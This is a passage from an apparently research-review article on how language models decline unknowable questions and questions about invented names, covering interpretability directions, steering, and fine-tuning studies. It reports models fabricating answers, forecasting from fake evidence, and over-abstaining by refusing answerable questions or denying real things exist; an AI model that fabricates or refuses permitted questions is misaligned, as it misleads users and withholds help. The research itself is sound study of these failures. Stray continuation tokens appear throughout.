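| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

Setting the unknown-entity latent to its natural value accounts for 12% of the gap, or about 3 percentage points. None of the four results for the latents is clearly different from zero. The average-difference directions account for much more of the gap, so recognition seems to influence abstention, but through more of the activations than one latent captures.

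In Llama 3.1 8B, setting the direction to its value for an unknown name makes the model abstain almost as often as it normally does for such names. Removing that value has little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information or compensate for the change. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the value has a large effect, but setting it is not enough to make the model abstain as it would for an unknown name.

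Che and Li also compared common and rare names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the activations at the last token of the common name into the question with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the value of the known-entity latent had no effect, so the useful information at that token was elsewhere in the activations.

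These results can be reconciled with the finding that Gemma declines far less after researchers remove the unknown-entity direction from its weights, because that edit acts on every layer and every token, while Che and Li changed one token at one layer. They measured the effect of this difference using another direction, which controls whether Gemma refuses to follow instructions. Removing it at a single place lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing it everywhere lowered them by 45.

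*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* also suggests that recognition is spread across many features. Removing all 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin lowered the probability of basketball from 72.8% to 42.3%. Removing the same number of random features lowered it by about as much. Another 106 features were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for the invented people, which made them candidates for a general recognition signal. Removing them had less effect than removing a larger set of random features.

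In the post, adding the Jordan features at twice their normal strength did make basketball the top choice for Batkin, at 12.5%. But features specific to Jordan presumably include some for basketball, so this does not show that the model had come to recognize Batkin. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment, raising the "known answer" features made the model answer "chess", which is better evidence that those features represent recognition rather than facts about one person.

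The critiques leave the Claude 3.5 Haiku account largely untested. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outside researchers can only look for similar features in open models. Nobody has yet swapped the values that the "known answer" features naturally take on questions about Jordan and Batkin, as Che and Li did with the values of Gemma's latents.

### Unknowable questions with familiar names

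A latent that responds to unfamiliar names cannot be the reason a model declines to answer "Who will win the United States presidential election of 2036?" or "What is that stranger thinking?" The first question names a country and an office that any model will recognize, and the second contains no name, so the latent would not activate for either. If recognizing the United States has any effect, it should make an answer more likely.

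Declining by default could help more, since the "can't answer" features are active in every chat until something suppresses them. If suppressing them takes a known answer, they should stay active for an unknowable question. But a known name may be enough, as Karpathy's apparently was. If names are always enough, Claude 3.5 Haiku should be prone to make something up when asked what Michael Jordan is thinking right now.

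But models generally do well on questions about the future, most of which contain familiar names. Wording such as "will" or "right now" therefore probably strengthens the tendency to decline independently of names. Lindsey and colleagues report that the "can't answer" features are active when the assistant questions a premise or says that it has too little information. Replies to questions about things that don't exist and things that can't be known both fit that description, so name recognition and wording could both act through these features.

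A researcher could test whether the same mechanism makes the model decline questions about unfamiliar names and questions whose answers it cannot know. They could ask which sport Batkin plays and what Jordan is thinking right now, and raise the "known answer" features in both cases. If those features only affect refusals caused by unfamiliar names, the model should name a sport for Batkin but still decline to report Jordan's thoughts. If it makes up an answer to both questions, both refusals depend on the same mechanism.

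Ferrando and colleagues found one latent that may connect the two kinds of ignorance without depending on names. They looked in Gemma 2B, an older chat model, for latents whose activity just before the answer differed between correct and wrong replies about films, cities and songs. The best one predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to passages such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", a report that police had not disclosed a man's condition, and a game announcement with its platforms still to be confirmed. A latent selected for predicting the model's own mistakes therefore also responds to descriptions of things that nobody knows yet or that someone has not made public. The test included only questions that have answers, so it does not show whether the latent is active when a user asks about 2036, or whether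 it makes the model decline.

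## Why recognition does not always lead to refusal

When a model names an author for *Starlight Reverie*, it may have failed to detect a problem with the title, which is a failure of recognition. Or it may have detected the problem, but the signal did not reach the part of the model that produces abstention. Du and Hu call this a failure of routing.

A model that fails to recognize an invented title needs more knowledge or a search tool. A model that recognizes the problem but answers anyway already has the information, so a better prompt or further training might be enough. Flan-T5 XXL is probably an example of the second kind, because when Slobodkin and colleagues told it that questions might be unanswerable, it became much better at choosing which to decline, even though they gave no hint of which ones were unanswerable.

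To tell the failures apart, researchers check a model's activations for a signal when it makes up an answer. If a probe finds one, a routing failure is the more likely explanation, unless the probe relies on a cue that the model does not use. Llama 3.1 8B answers many SelfAware questions that a probe easily flags. This looks like a routing failure, but the wording in that dataset makes unanswerable questions too easy to identify, so matched questions provide better evidence.

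### Impossible problems in mathematics and code

Du and Hu wrote 800 pairs of mathematics problems and 800 pairs of Python expressions. The items in each pair use the same kind of operation, but one has an answer and the other breaks a formal rule, for example by dividing by zero. One of the impossible expressions, `(1).startswith("1")`, tests whether the number 1 begins with the character "1". Python allows this test only for text and raises an error, but models sometimes answer "True". Within each set, the length of a prompt barely predicts whether it is solvable.

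They ran 11 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and built a simple probe for each:

1. Find the 100 directions along which the activations for solvable problems vary most.
2. Remove those directions from all activations, which should remove much of the information about topic and phrasing.
3. Subtract the average of what remains for solvable problems from the average for impossible ones. The result is the recognition direction.
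4. Score new problems by how closely their remaining activations point in this direction.

The AUROC averaged 0.939 over the 11 models and two sets, and ranged from 0.841 to 0.993. Without the removal step, it averaged 0.907. The same direction separated hard solvable problems from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61, so the probe was not simply detecting difficulty.

Du and Hu's results for eight models are less even when split by category. The AUROC for division by zero was at least 0.97 in every model, but for inverses of matrices that have none, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.96. A zero after a division sign is visible in the prompt, much like the year 2036 in a question about an election, whereas a model has to calculate to find out that a matrix has no inverse.

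Du and Hu illustrate routing failure with the Python expression above and the cotangent of −540°. Both examples come from categories where detection was weak (AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.89 and 0.67 to 0.87), so failed recognition may have contributed to these errors.

### From recognition to the reply

To test whether recognition contributes to refusal, Du and Hu compared the recognition direction with the direction for refusing harmful requests, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. The two were nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.087 (about 85°), slightly higher than random directions would show.

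Low alignment with this direction is not necessarily a fault, because the correct reply to 7 ÷ 0, "it is undefined", is not a refusal. In the replies Du and Hu examined, models never explicitly declined an impossible problem, but they described the difficulty when they noticed it. Du and Hu therefore built another direction from the replies to impossible problems, subtracting the average activation where a model answered anyway from the average where it acknowledged the difficulty. For three models on both sets, this new direction had a mean cosine similarity of 0.40 with the recognition direction.

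The models acknowledged between 31% and 58% of the impossible problems as impossible, depending on the model and the set. A positive cosine here means that the problems a model answered anyway had, on average, a weaker recognition signal than the ones it acknowledged. Weak recognition therefore seems to explain some of the made-up answers, and routing failure cannot explain all of them.

Steering shows that the recognition direction can influence replies. Du and Hu added this direction while four models worked on solvable problems, and counted how many problems the models now wrongly called invalid. They also subtracted it on problems that a model had acknowledged were impossible, and counted how many it now answered. The table gives the change at the most effective strength, in percentage points above the effect of a random direction.

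| Model | Maths, adding | Maths, subtracting | Code, adding | Code, subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

All these changes turn good replies into bad ones. It is more useful to add the direction on impossible problems, to stop a model from making up answers. Du and Hu tried this on 16 models with a coarser, automatic scoring method. At the best strength, the rate of made-up answers fell by an average of 13 percentage points in mathematics and 9 in code.

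The steering strengths ranged from 5 to 40 times the standard deviation of the problems' normal scores, and Mistral 7B's 35-point change in code required the highest. Che and Li's objection to steering with Gemma's latents applies here too, since a model can respond to extreme values that it never reaches without steering. Several models also produced gibberish at high strengths.

The table relies on labels that language models helped assign under a written rubric. One of the researchers reviewed uncertain cases but not every reply. A recheck of 37 apparent successes for Mistral 7B in code rejected 10 of them, and the 35-point figure already reflects that correction.

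The recognition signal was already strong in six base models, with a mean AUROC of 0.977 on the mathematics problems, so it does not come from training models as assistants. Its cosine with the refusal direction was low in those models too, and changed by only 0.037 on average in their assistant versions.

Du and Hu studied formal impossibility, which differs from both kinds of ignorance in the questions about 2036 and *Starlight Reverie*, so their results may not carry over to those questions. Their mathematics set deliberately excludes future values, and neither it nor their code set contains private facts or invented names. Du and Hu also tested questions about short passages. When the passage contained the answer, adding a recognition direction generally had a smaller effect than in mathematics and code, from 4 to 24 points. When the passage lacked the answer, they could not reliably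 measure the effect of subtracting the direction, because each model had acknowledged the gap at most four times without steering.

### Three directions in one model

Itai and colleagues paired invented names with real ones, such as *Starlight Reverie* with *Pride and Prejudice*. They also made pairs for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests. An ambiguous question might ask when the film *Casino Royale* came out, while its partner specifies the 2006 film. Each kind of pair gave its own direction in Qwen3-4B.

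At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine similarity between directions was 0.163 for ambiguity and invented names, 0.190 for invented names and harmful requests, and 0.092 for ambiguity and harmful requests. The directions came from slightly different layers, which may lower these values a little.

Despite the low cosines, steering for one kind of question also affected others. When asked who wrote the national anthem of "Pineworth", Qwen3-4B correctly replied that Pineworth is not a real nation. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the ambiguity direction, the model said Pineworth came from a series of fantasy novels and credited the anthem to the novels' author. The ambiguity direction influenced abstention on invented names but not on harmful requests, while each of the other two directions influenced abstention on all three kinds of question.

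When asked who edits the *Canberra Times*, the model first replied that it could not confirm the current editor without real-time data. After the direction for invented names was subtracted, it gave a made-up editor's name. Itai and colleagues classify this question as ambiguous because it specifies no date, but the model first answered it as a question about the present. The direction for invented names may therefore also affect abstention on unknowable questions, though a single example cannot show how often.

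### Nearly perpendicular directions with a shared part

Other studies of the same geometry seem to disagree. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan) found almost no alignment between abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing harmful requests, while *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found strong alignment. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined directions for missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises into one abstention direction and got results in between. The table shows cosines with the direction for harmful requests.

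| Study | Kind of ignorance | Models | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Lack of knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.049 on average, at most 0.183 |
| Du and Hu | Formal impossibility | 11 models | 0.087 after removal, 0.240 without |
| Itai and colleagues | Invented names | Qwen3-4B | 0.190 |
| Lim and colleagues | Three kinds combined | 3 models | 0.25–0.68 |
| Son and colleagues | Invented or unsupported subjects | 6 models | 0.70–0.79 |

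Part of the conflict is only apparent, because any two directions less than 180° apart each have a positive cosine with the direction halfway between them. If the cosine between the two is *c*, each has a cosine of √((1 + *c*)/2) with the halfway direction. This is 0.94 for *c* = 0.75, but still 0.74 for *c* = 0.087 and 0.71 for perpendicular directions. Son and colleagues report that each of their directions has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on a common direction, which restates the cosines between their directions.

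If every pair among three directions has a cosine of *c*, the best single direction captures (1 + 2*c*)/3 of their total squared length, which is 33% when they are perpendicular. Lim and colleagues found cosines of 0.24 to 0.57 between the directions for their three kinds of ignorance, and their combined direction captured 55% to 67%. Since this method always produces a leading direction, they used steering to test whether theirs affected behaviour.

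Even when the cosine between two directions is low, moving the activations along one can also affect how the model handles the other kind of question. With a cosine of 0.19, moving the activations 16 units along one direction moves them about 3 units along the other. Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects even at small strengths, so a large movement meant for one kind of question could easily influence another.

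The choice of comparison prompts also affects how similar refusal directions appear. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, derived directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of requests beyond a model's abilities. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. For ten of the 11, they subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from one corner to the other two have a cosine of 0.5. A shared pool can therefore produce cosines of this size even if two kinds of refusal have nothing else in common.

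### What raises or lowers the cosine

Son and colleagues used 213 sets of closely matched prompts. A set might include one question asking for an invented person's phone number and another asking for a real private individual's. They kept a set only if all six models declined both questions and answered two harmless versions. Their directions should therefore reflect the decision to decline as well as the reason for it. Du and Hu included impossible problems whether or not a model recognized that anything was wrong, so their recognition direction should reflect less of the decision to decline.

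Aaliyan's result shows that this cannot be the full explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 82% of the questions beyond its knowledge even though the two directions were almost perpendicular. The similar topics in Son and colleagues' prompts may have raised their cosines, and a model might decline to give an invented person's phone number partly for privacy reasons. Son and colleagues also report the cosine at the layer where it is highest, but the highest value at any layer in Aaliyan's test was only 0.183.

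Omitting the removal step in Du and Hu's method also has a large effect, raising the mean cosine from 0.087 to 0.240. Gemma 3 4B has the unusually high values of 0.53 for mathematics and 0.78 for code, and excluding it lowers the mean without the step to about 0.20. When Du and Hu applied the step to both directions rather than only the recognition direction, the mean was 0.097. They attribute most of the extra alignment seen without the step to topic, format and sentence structure.

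That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the removed part also contains information about impossibility. A probe restricted to it had a mean AUROC of 0.890. The model computes with its full activations, so 0.240 is arguably the better measure of the overlap between the two directions during normal use, while 0.087 is better for the signal that remains after removal. Neither value is close to full alignment, except perhaps in Gemma 3 4B. Lim and colleagues also found the greatest overlap in a Gemma 3 model, so the amount of overlap probably depends on the model family.

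### Signals for the problem and signals for declining

The results make more sense if a model has partly separate signals for different problems, and these signals influence some of the same machinery for declining. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals in much the same way, even on harmless prompts, but the wording of the refusals depended on the direction. A sparse autoencoder showed a core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to a few. Son and colleagues found that the two kinds of refusal they studied differed markedly only in the final layers. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also consistent with this explanation, since they become active for several kinds of question.

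Strengthening the common part makes a model abstain more often without improving its judgement. When Lim and colleagues added their combined direction to three models answering trivia questions, the models abstained on 88% to 93% of questions they had previously answered. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama 3.1 8B replied that there was no record of such a person, although the answer is Cleopatra.

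The model declined for different reasons depending on which direction was added. Lim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B what a computer network called vBNS had installed in 1999 and gave it a passage containing the answer. When they added the missing-evidence direction, the model replied that the passage did not contain the information. When they added the false-premise direction, it described vBNS, a real network, as unknown and possibly nonexistent. A developer who uses the false-premise direction to reduce made-up answers could therefore cause a model to deny that real things exist.

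### The missing comparison

None of these studies uses matched pairs of both kinds to compare unknowable questions with questions about nonexistent entities in one model. Lim and colleagues come close. Adding their combined direction raised abstention on 50 questions involving time, but they did not derive a separate direction from those questions. Wagner's probes partly transferred between SelfAware and invented countries, but SelfAware's questions are not matched and few of them are about the future.

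Researchers could use matched pairs of questions to study a model's activations as well as its replies. One set would pair past elections with future ones, and the other would pair real novels with invented ones, with only the year or title changing within a pair. A researcher could derive a direction from each set at the same layer, using the full activations, and measure the cosine between the two directions. Splitting each set in half and comparing the directions from the halves would show how high a cosine to expect for a single kind of question. Without that baseline, a cosine of 0.5 between the two kinds would be hard to interpret.

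The same experiment could help distinguish failures of recognition from failures of routing. If a model makes up an author for *Starlight Reverie* and its activations resemble those for *Pride and Prejudice*, recognition has probably failed. If the activations instead resemble those for invented titles that the model declines to discuss, routing is the more likely cause. The experiment would again need obscure real novels, such as *The Rebel of the Family*, to check that the activations distinguish invented titles from unfamiliar ones.

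## What training teaches about each kind of ignorance

Developers can teach a model to abstain by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of questions with example replies. If a question asks who will win the 2036 election, anyone can write the reply ("nobody can know yet"), and it is right for every model trained before the vote. Developers can create thousands more examples by changing the office, the country and the year.

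When a training example asks who wrote *The Rebel of the Family*, the right reply depends on whether the model has already stored Linton's name as the answer. If it has, the reply "I don't know" teaches it to withhold information it has stored. If it hasn't, the reply "Linton" teaches it to name authors it hasn't stored.

When a title is invented, "there seems to be no such novel" is the right reply for every model. But a model can only learn to connect that reply with a signal it already has, which may be unfamiliarity. Unless the training set also includes obscure real titles, the model may learn to give the same reply about those.

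### Matching the examples to the model

The usual way to match the examples to a model has four steps:

1. Ask the model many questions with known answers.
2. Sort the questions into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
3. Keep the correct answers for the first group, and write "I don't know" as the reply for the second.
4. Fine-tune the model on both groups.

An early version comes from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) still chose it for its "broad adoption". In the main form of R-Tuning, step 3 keeps the correct answer in every example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". One variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. Another asks the model each question ten times and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure, so it can sort them without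 the correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on questions about invented concepts and on unanswerable questions from SelfAware. After R-Tuning, the models declined 96% to 99% of the questions about invented concepts and 91% to 97% of the unanswerable ones, compared with at most 21% and 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers gave no refusal rates for answerable questions alongside these results, so the models may have become more likely to decline questions of any kind. On one set of real facts from unfamiliar subject areas, two of the three models' confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones better after R-Tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning, while the third model's did so less well.

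Marking answers right or wrong is also a crude test of what a model has stored. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead gives each question a knowledge score and uses it to weight the training examples. The resulting models were about as accurate as models fine-tuned the usual way and better at expressing uncertainty on questions they could not answer.

### Training on facts the model has not stored

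Fine-tuning sets often contain facts that are new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on Google's PaLM 2-M. They collected 170 of the model's answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none was right. One unknown fact was the answer to "Where is Benedict located?" The model suggested several American states, but the expected answer was Hubbard County.

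They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them it got worse at answering other questions. Its accuracy on test questions, in percent, was roughly

36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

where *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and *u* is the same for unknown facts. Suppose that half of a set is unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything should score about 36.4%. A similar formula held for types of question that were missing from the training set, so the damage was not limited to one subject.

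Stopping training early avoided most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also tried changing the reply for every unknown fact to "I don't know". The table shows the results for all the test questions, in percent, when half of the training facts were unknown and training stopped at the best point.

| Reply used for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
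| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

Wrong answers fell by about 35 percentage points, but correct answers also fell, by about 7 points. This second drop is over-abstention, in which a model declines questions it could have answered. All the questions were about real things, so the experiment does not show what the model would have done with an invented name.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for why the new replies help. A model has little to go on when it tries to fit unfamiliar training examples, but it can reduce its average error by giving the same guess to all of them:

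blind guess = argmin<sub>*P*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*(*P*, *s<sub>i</sub>*)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the target for example *i*, and *L* measures how badly a distribution of replies *P* fits that target. Kang and colleagues proposed that the model defaults to this guess whenever it later sees an unfamiliar question.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with four options. In one training set, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's probabilities for B and C came to 50% each. When the training answers covered all four options equally, its guesses on unfamiliar questions spread over all four.

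Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar ones, and it learned to give that reply mainly to unfamiliar test questions. They then trained another model with just as many "I don't know" replies, but without matching them to unfamiliar questions. This model gave the reply about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions. The replies therefore have to be matched to the questions that are unfamiliar to the particular model being trained.

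Rewards had a similar effect. In training by trial and error, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but increasingly abstained on them when abstaining scored 0. With abstaining scored at 0, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

Kang and colleagues did not test invented names. If their explanation is right, a model that has stored neither *Starlight Reverie* nor *The Rebel of the Family* should default to "I don't know" for both, but it would still not have learned to tell them apart. It may also not default to that answer for the 2036 election, since nothing in that question is unfamiliar.

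### Losing the ability to abstain

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's existing ability to abstain. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two sets of invented facts and one of recent news. Before this training, the models declined to answer questions about unfamiliar things. Afterwards, human raters found no acknowledgement of ignorance in either model's answers to a separate set of questions about fictitious, unverifiable matters.

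R-Tuning did not prevent this. Between 0% and 19% of replies were appropriate, although the same method had produced refusal rates above 95% on invented concepts in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. One possible reason is that the models were trained on answers about many unfamiliar names and learned them almost perfectly. They may then have treated a new unfamiliar name as one more name with an answer.

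Shen and colleagues raised the share of appropriate replies to between 95% and 100% with two changes. They updated only a small part of the model's weights. They also made a copy of each training example with an invented name in place of the original, and penalized the model if it responded to the copy differently than it had before training. The score covers only questions that call for abstention, so it does not measure how often the models declined questions about obscure real things.

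### Training on invented terms

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, trained models directly on invented terms. They searched for each term with three search engines and in a large text collection, and kept only the terms they could not find. Many of their questions pair an invented term with a real one, and the reply explains the real term and says that the invented one does not exist.

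The experiment used 400 pairs of training runs. Both runs in a pair used the same number of examples, but in one, questions of this kind replaced about 13% of the general examples. The table shows the median effect of the replacement, in percentage points. The test used new terms from topics that were not in the training set.

| Model | Score on invented terms | Said they lacked information on a real term | Gave a substantive answer on real terms |
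|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.10 | +1.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | +1.15 | +0.19 | +1.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +1.84 | +2.33 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | +25.91 | +1.41 | +0.87 |

Explicit refusals and substantive answers could both increase because the models ignored the real terms less often. Gemma therefore improved a lot on invented terms with a small average loss, while Llama hardly changed. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel did not break down the results for real terms by how well known the terms were, so Gemma's extra refusals could be concentrated on obscure terms, where denying that a term exists does the most damage. They also did not test unknowable questions, so these runs don't show whether training on invented terms helps a model decline to predict an election.

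### Training on questions about time

Training a model to decline unknowable questions can also make it decline ordinary ones. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to decline questions that were ambiguous about time or concerned events after its training data ended. With about 2,000 such examples, the model also declined about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, compared with almost none before. Its refusal rate on other kinds of question it should decline rose from about 40% to 50%.

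The second change was no larger than the increase in refusals on trivia, so it may not be useful transfer. When Jain and colleagues added an equal number of answerable questions about dated events, both increases disappeared. The first version had probably just become more likely to decline questions in general. They did not report results for invented names separately or sort the trivia questions by how obscure their subjects were.

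In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on many kinds of refusals. The model then refused 31.8% of harmless, answerable questions that resembled the ones it should refuse, up from 1.3%. Adding one of these answerable look-alikes to the training set for roughly every ten refusals reduced this to 18.2%. Training the model to begin each reply with a marker showing whether it was refusing or responding reduced it further, to 13.3%. A developer can also adjust how readily the model refuses by changing how probable the refusal marker must be before the model produces it.

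### Forecasts based on invented evidence

A model that declines a question about the future when it is asked alone may still answer if the question comes with impressive data. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked 12 large models whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later. Over such a short period, the direction is close to a coin flip. The models could make a forecast, search the web for information available up to that day, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable.

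The models made a forecast 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when given two past prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of technical indicators. The forecasts made with the full panel were slightly worse than answering "50%" every time. When the panel belonged to a different company, the rate fell to 3.5%, so the relevance of the data affected whether the models made a forecast.

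Aggarwal then replaced the numbers with figures for the same asset from other dates, a swap the models could not detect. In this experiment, the forecast rate was 24.5% with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel in which every figure had been replaced. The models were responding to the appearance of the evidence rather than its content.

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. Three Claude models account for most of the effect. Four other models never made a forecast, although most replies from one of them were unreadable. Three more nearly always made one, and two responded weakly. In the original test, when Aggarwal told the models to judge first whether the question was knowable, the forecast rate with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. The models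 could evidently recognize the problem but often did not act on it, which resembles a failure of routing.

### The future tense or knowability

Aggarwal next trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unknowable cases included a detailed panel of data that did not help answer the question. Matching cases included a panel that did settle the question, so the model could not succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw data.

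To score the results, Aggarwal used Youden's J:

J = share of unknowable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined

This is the simple accuracy score that Paulhus and Harms used for over-claiming, applied to abstention. A model scores 0 if it declines everything or declines nothing. Aggarwal multiplies the result by 100, so a perfect score is 100.

Across six training runs, the small model's J was 62 to 100 on cryptocurrency prices, 83 to 100 on sports, and 75 to 100 on weather. In these tests it never declined an answerable question, such as whether a figure in the panel was above 42.6. The training set included 24 sports questions, but J on sports stayed between 83 and 100 when Aggarwal removed them. Weather is the weakest test because its panel included a rain forecast that may have had some value. On the 40 original share-price cases, the trained model never made a forecast,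 but when given two past prices, it chose a useless web search in 27 of them.

These scores have a serious weakness. In the three new subjects, every unknowable question contained the word "will", and none of the answerable ones did. A program that declined any question with "will" in it would have scored 100 without judging whether anything was knowable.

Aggarwal therefore tested the model on 240 new synthetic questions, with both answerable and unknowable questions in each tense. An answerable question about the future might be whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. An unknowable question in the present-tense group might be whether a die someone has already rolled and covered shows a six. The table compares the trained model with a program that declines every question about the future.

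| Question | Number | Declined by the tense rule | Declined by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, present | 72 | 0% | 3% |
| Answerable, future | 48 | 100% | 0% |
| Unknowable, present | 54 | 0% | 100% |
| Unknowable, future | 66 | 100% | 100% |

The rule of refusing every future-tense question has a J of 0 within each tense. The model's J is 97 for the present and 100 for the future, so it learned more than that rule. A separate training run gave the same values.

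It is less clear what the model did learn. Many of the unknowable questions contain words such as "fair", "hidden" or "covered", which the model could use as cues instead of "will". Aggarwal points out that the panels on shares and cryptocurrencies contain no such words, yet the model still declined to forecast from them. But those questions do contain "will", so neither test removes both cues. The experiment shows that a model can learn more than a tense rule from a training set balanced by tense, but a set containing only questions about the future might still teach that rule.

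Aggarwal treats false premises as a different problem and does not test invented names. The answerable questions also don't test how the model handles obscure entities, because it could always read or calculate the answer from the prompt. A model could pass all of these tests and still make up an author for *Starlight Reverie*.

### When the format leaves no room to reason

The trained model did well only when the prompt let it write out some reasoning. With a prompt that asked for just a decision and a probability, J varied widely between training runs. One run scored 83, 100 and 88 on cryptocurrency, sports and weather, while another scored 0 on all three. On the crossed questions, J fell to 18 or 19 for the present tense and to between 62 and 79 for the future.

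In most runs on the main training set, the model came to run a pointless web search instead of declining, and it seldom made a forecast. A version trained without the 24 sports questions did worse. In one of its four runs, it forecast a definite probability for all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions that came with a full panel.

The short format also caused over-abstention. One run of the main version declined 45.8% of the answerable weather questions in this format, but none when it could reason first. A developer who tested only the longer format would miss both problems.

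### Learning from one missing fact

*AbstentionBench* showed that reasoning training can make abstention worse, but a little further training may partly reverse this. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a single arithmetic problem about the cost of a long payphone call, with the price of the first minutes left out. Before this training, Qwen3-4B often wrote in its reasoning that a problem lacked a value it needed, but in more than two out of five of those cases it made up the value and answered anyway.

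For each of ten updates, the model wrote 32 attempts at the problem. Li and Gu compared its probabilities for each next token with those of an unchanged copy instructed to abstain if a question was unanswerable. They then adjusted the model's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's. The training used no correct answers or labels.

The tests covered mathematics, history and graduate-level science. The table shows the results in percent.

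| Model | Correct on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions | Wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before | 47.0 | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after | 86.1 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B before | 47.8 | 92.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after | 85.9 | 89.1 | 2.6 |

The gain was much larger than the rise in wrong abstentions, so a lower threshold for abstaining does not fully explain it. When Li and Gu restored the missing price and trained Qwen3-4B on the complete problem, its score on unanswerable questions was 45.8%, no better than before. Training on five short prompts with missing information but no mathematics raised the score to 76.7% on average. The models therefore seem to have learned something about missing information, not just arithmetic.

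This is transfer between subjects, though, not between the two kinds of ignorance. These questions would become answerable if the missing detail were supplied, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues define a question with an unknown answer as one that more detail would not help. Li and Gu's tests had no questions about the future, no invented names and no comparison of famous with obscure things. When told to abstain, a model can already detect certain problems, and their method teaches it to act on them. If a model took *Starlight Reverie* for a real novel even with that instruction, it would have no abstention to learn from.

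## Checking nonexistence in practice

A model's reply that there is no novel called *Starlight Reverie* happens to be correct, but a reader has to look the title up to confirm it. How much a failed search proves depends on where the reader looks.

### Lists that decide what exists

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use. Version 18.0 specifies 3,972 emoji. The list is complete because a picture becomes a standard emoji only when the Unicode Consortium adds it. An animal that isn't on the list therefore has no standard emoji, and *m* is zero in the formula for missing memories.

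The answer still depends on the version, since the Consortium adds emoji almost every year. It also depends on the exact question, because a messaging app may offer its own sticker of an animal that has no emoji.

### The seahorse emoji

Unicode has no seahorse emoji, but many people are sure they remember one. In September 2025, ChatGPT became the subject of a popular joke for making the same mistake. *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, an article by the news site heise, reports that ChatGPT (running GPT-5) alternated between yes and no and printed horses, unicorns and sea animals before it reached the right answer. Claude did little better. Gemini and Meta AI simply said there was no such emoji.

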